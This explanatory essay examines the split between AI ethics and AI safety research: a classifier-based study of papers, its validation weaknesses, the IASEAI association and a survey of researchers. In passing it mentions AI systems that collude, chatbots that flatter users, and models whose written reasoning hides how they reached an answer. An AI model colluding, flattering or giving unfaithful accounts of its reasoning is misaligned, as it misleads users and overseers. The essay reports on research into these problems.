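- **Compartmentalized coexistence** means acknowledging the other side while pursuing a separate agenda.
- **Critical bridging** means looking for problems to work on together while stating the remaining disagreements openly.

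GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or more counts as high. The analysis excludes 19 papers because their full text could not be obtained.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
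|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| **Compartmentalized coexistence** | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Disengagement" is too harsh a word for what the scores in the first row detect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but a paper also scores low if its subject has nothing to do with the other field. Someone who measures errors in facial recognition doesn't need to discuss machines that resist shutdown. Nobody can say whether 95.4 percent is unusual without knowing how often researchers in two other neighbouring fields, such as cardiology and nutrition, discuss each other's positions.

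Open hostility was also rare, appearing in fewer than 1 percent of the papers, far less than the quarrels over the pause letter would suggest. Some of the difference must come from where people publish, since an angry critic can write an essay much faster than a conference paper.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Some argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Ethics researchers have reasons for confrontation, so this needn't mean that they are less reasonable. Safety papers were more likely to coexist or to bridge, but mainly because they mentioned the other field more often. About 40 percent of safety papers referred to ethics, while 25 percent of ethics papers referred to safety. Among papers that referred to the other field, roughly 5 percent of those in each field were bridging.

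### How far to trust the classifier

The small numbers in the table depend heavily on the language model's classifications. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked these by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

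The human raters' initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is poor for a distinction that determines the whole table. The raters then read the model's explanations wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

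The second pair of figures is respectable, but it doesn't measure independent agreement. People who read a fluent explanation may accept it because it is persuasive. A fairer test would have given the same papers to new judges without showing them the model's reasons.

A small error rate among the disengaged papers could also change the other rows a great deal. If the model misclassified 1 percent of them, about 34 papers belong in other rows, more than it placed in radical confrontation. Errors of that size might change the ranking of the rare modes, but they would not change the broad result that few papers discuss the other field at any length.

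### Same subjects, different questions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also read the titles and abstracts to identify the risks and remedies that researchers in each field discuss. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers wrote about racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and people who can't appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote about catastrophic risks, AI agents that improve themselves or collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

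Other subjects appeared in both fields, although researchers often asked different questions about them.

| Subject | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Explaining AI systems** | Can the people whom a decision affects understand it and act on it? | What is happening inside the model, and can engineers monitor and control it? |
| **Inputs unlike the training data** | Does the system become less fair? | Does it perform worse? |
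| **Training data** | Who owns it, and does it contain illegal or abusive material? | What does the model memorise, and what can it learn to do? |
| **Regulation** | Who is liable and accountable? | Is the system technically reliable throughout its life? |

Researchers can share a subject and still do quite separate work. An engineer may find the part of a model that represents a person's sex and still have nothing useful to tell a woman whose loan application the model rejected. But the discovery might help a colleague find out why the model rejects women more often than men.

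The two fields engaged with each other most directly over values. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Similar shares dealt with methods of training a model to follow human preferences. Bridging papers used these methods to examine whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers questioned whether anyone could combine the values of people who disagree into a single target for a machine.

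Technical papers on robustness, by contrast, almost never discussed the other field's concerns. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with a system's resistance to attack and other disturbances, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. This counts against Baum's hope that technical research such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would interest both factions. Both do study inputs unlike the training data, but mostly in separate papers.

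That isn't necessarily a failure by Baum's standard, because some of the 3,373 disengaged papers may help with the other field's problems without discussing them. The scores don't capture this because they measure only what researchers discuss.

### Five problems to share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then examined the 163 papers in the three rare modes for subjects on which the fields might work together. They proposed five:

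| Problem | Why it needs both fields |
|---|---|
| **What evaluations can prove** | Researchers in both fields complain that tests don't measure what they claim to. A tool meant to detect whether a model is telling the truth may really be detecting the word "not". |
| **Safeguards that conflict** | Methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and it is harder to make a system both private and robust than to achieve either alone. |
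| **Open models** | If a company releases a model for anyone to download, criminals can misuse it. If it keeps the model closed, it also keeps the power to decide who can use it and at what price. |
| **Many AI systems together** | Systems that are safe on their own may collude, or may all fail at once because they share a component. |
| **Public oversight of the AI race** | Competition discourages caution, and outside auditors need both technical knowledge and the authority to enforce their findings. |

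The case for the first problem is the strongest. Of the 163 papers, roughly three-quarters from each field discussed what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe. Roytburg and Miller suggest something similar, a shared test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. Researchers who built such a test would quickly learn whether improving a model on one requirement made it worse on the other.

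The fourth rests on little existing cooperation, since only six papers addressed it. The fifth, public oversight, came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers. This imbalance is odd, since accountability has always been a central concern of AI ethics. It may have more to do with which ethics papers discuss safety than with what ethics researchers care about.

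A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the papers into these themes, and nobody checked its work against an independent reading. It classified papers as disputing a risk or remedy in about 1 percent of cases and endorsing it in 71 percent. That is a surprising amount of agreement for a collection that includes 32 papers chosen for being confrontational. Critics may agree about most dangers but object to how others describe them. The model may also have overcounted agreement.

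### Why the bridge stops at problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend connecting the two fields' research problems, but not their communities or worldviews. They say sociologists and anthropologists would have to spend time with both communities to find out whether anyone could bring them together, which counting papers can't establish. They also doubt that the communities should merge, because separate communities can pursue independent ideas that a forced merger might dilute. But they expect shared problems to create new places for people from both fields to meet.

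This resembles Baum's overlapping measures, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask for less. Baum wanted presentists and futurists to join a new faction of societalists, and concern for society to become normal throughout AI research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave people in the communities they already have. A researcher who thinks longtermism is dangerous can help build a better test without softening that criticism.

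Baum's approach and critical bridging also treat disagreement differently. Baum looked for measures that both sides could support from their own positions, so that they could set aside the argument over priorities. That method gives no answer when safeguards conflict, because the two positions then lead to different prescriptions. Suppose a company can filter more toxic language only by making its model worse at understanding a minority's dialect. Researchers can measure both effects together, but somebody must still decide how much of one harm to accept to prevent the other. Critical bridging makes that choice explicit, which makes agreement harder to reach but probably more durable.

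Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that money and institutional rivalry may be the main causes of the hostility. A list of shared problems changes neither. They also set aside cases in which one field can succeed only if the other loses, which are the cases presentists had in mind when they accused futurists of taking their funding.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has nevertheless tried to bring the communities together. Its name includes both fields, and its president is Stuart Russell, who rebutted Etzioni in 2016. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, the idea for it came after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, as progress towards international cooperation stalled. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit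 in November 2024.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, just before an international summit on AI. The conference was free, but people had to apply for an invitation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave a keynote address by video link, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Well-known people from both research communities took part, including Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Kate Crawford and Margaret Mitchell. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Mitchell had publicly rejected in 2023, and Crawford had called the fear of superintelligence a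 distraction in 2016.

The meeting ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). A second meeting took place at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. CDAC Network says the first meeting drew thousands. Attendance may have fallen sharply, but it is more likely that the two counts include different people.

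Ethics was part of the 2026 programme. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI, human values and social norms that included Marc Rotenberg, who signed the pause letter, and a speaker from the human rights group WITNESS. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes a workshop on working across disciplines, which the German research centre helped to organise.

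The association now has more than 2,000 members. Mitchell sits on the community committee of its council with her Hugging Face colleague Sasha Luccioni and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate. These are stronger commitments than signing a statement, since council members help decide the association's policies.

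Much of the association's support, however, comes from the futurists' side. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.85 million in general support in a grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another $1.95 million in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Mitchell once said that the pause letter served the interests of the institute's supporters, and she now helps to guide an association that it funds. She may have decided that she could influence the association from inside, or that its funding mattered less than its work. Critics who believe that longtermist money directs AI research could see the grants as a reason to stay away.

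Roytburg and Miller praise the association as a first act of unification but note that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Otherwise, the two communities may attend the same conference but continue to work separately.

The association does much of what writers on reconciliation had called for, but nothing in its history shows that their papers led to it. CDAC Network traces its founding to the British summit and to Russell's committee. The two studies of published research can't show that the papers had an influence either. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, so their figures show a gap but not whether it has narrowed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study covers research from 2018 onward, starting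 the year after Baum's paper appeared online, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Even a clear rise in cooperation after 2017 could have come from better funding, new regulation or the release of ChatGPT.

### What keeps researchers apart

For *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, a team from the University of Toronto and McGill University surveyed 93 experts on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The team recruited mainly through the association's 2026 conference and asked the experts what obstacles they faced, particularly in research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork.

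Such research matters for the first of the five shared problems. A computer can count how often a chatbot flatters its users, but researchers have to study those users to learn whether the flattery changes their decisions. Experts in every discipline valued this research more than they practised it, although technical researchers valued it less than social researchers did.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that the experts disagree much about danger. They rated four risks, and on average they placed both biased decisions and human extinction in the more serious half. The disciplines largely agreed on how serious the risks were, and governance researchers differed only in thinking them more imminent. One participant said that the two communities have the same goals but use different methods.

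But people who attend a conference on safe *and* ethical AI have already shown some interest in both. Those who think one of the fields is worthless probably didn't attend, and their answers would have been the most useful. The team also sorted attendees by discipline rather than by community, so a "technical" researcher might work on fairness.

Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines much less often than the others. One philosopher said it was hard to find and connect people who knew about human-centred AI. Another participant thought people in the social sciences should also approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation. The conference disappointed some participants. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a social researcher said that the attempts to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year".

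The experts rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with human subjects, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Finding participants scored 1.8, finding collaborators 1.7, and damage to one's career 0.9. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. A researcher who wants to work across the divide may still choose a project that costs a few hundred dollars and takes a few months.

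Some individual cases were severe, which the averages do not show. Several young researchers had supervisors who discouraged work with human subjects. One doctoral student planned to slip socially important questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A woman who worked on theory avoided studies with human subjects because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

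To help such people, the team recommends joint supervision, fellowships that include research with human subjects, and grants large enough to pay for that research. The team also warns against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a badly designed study so that it looks well grounded. If a conference required every safety paper to include a study with human participants, but nobody was trained to design one, many of the studies would probably be human-washed.
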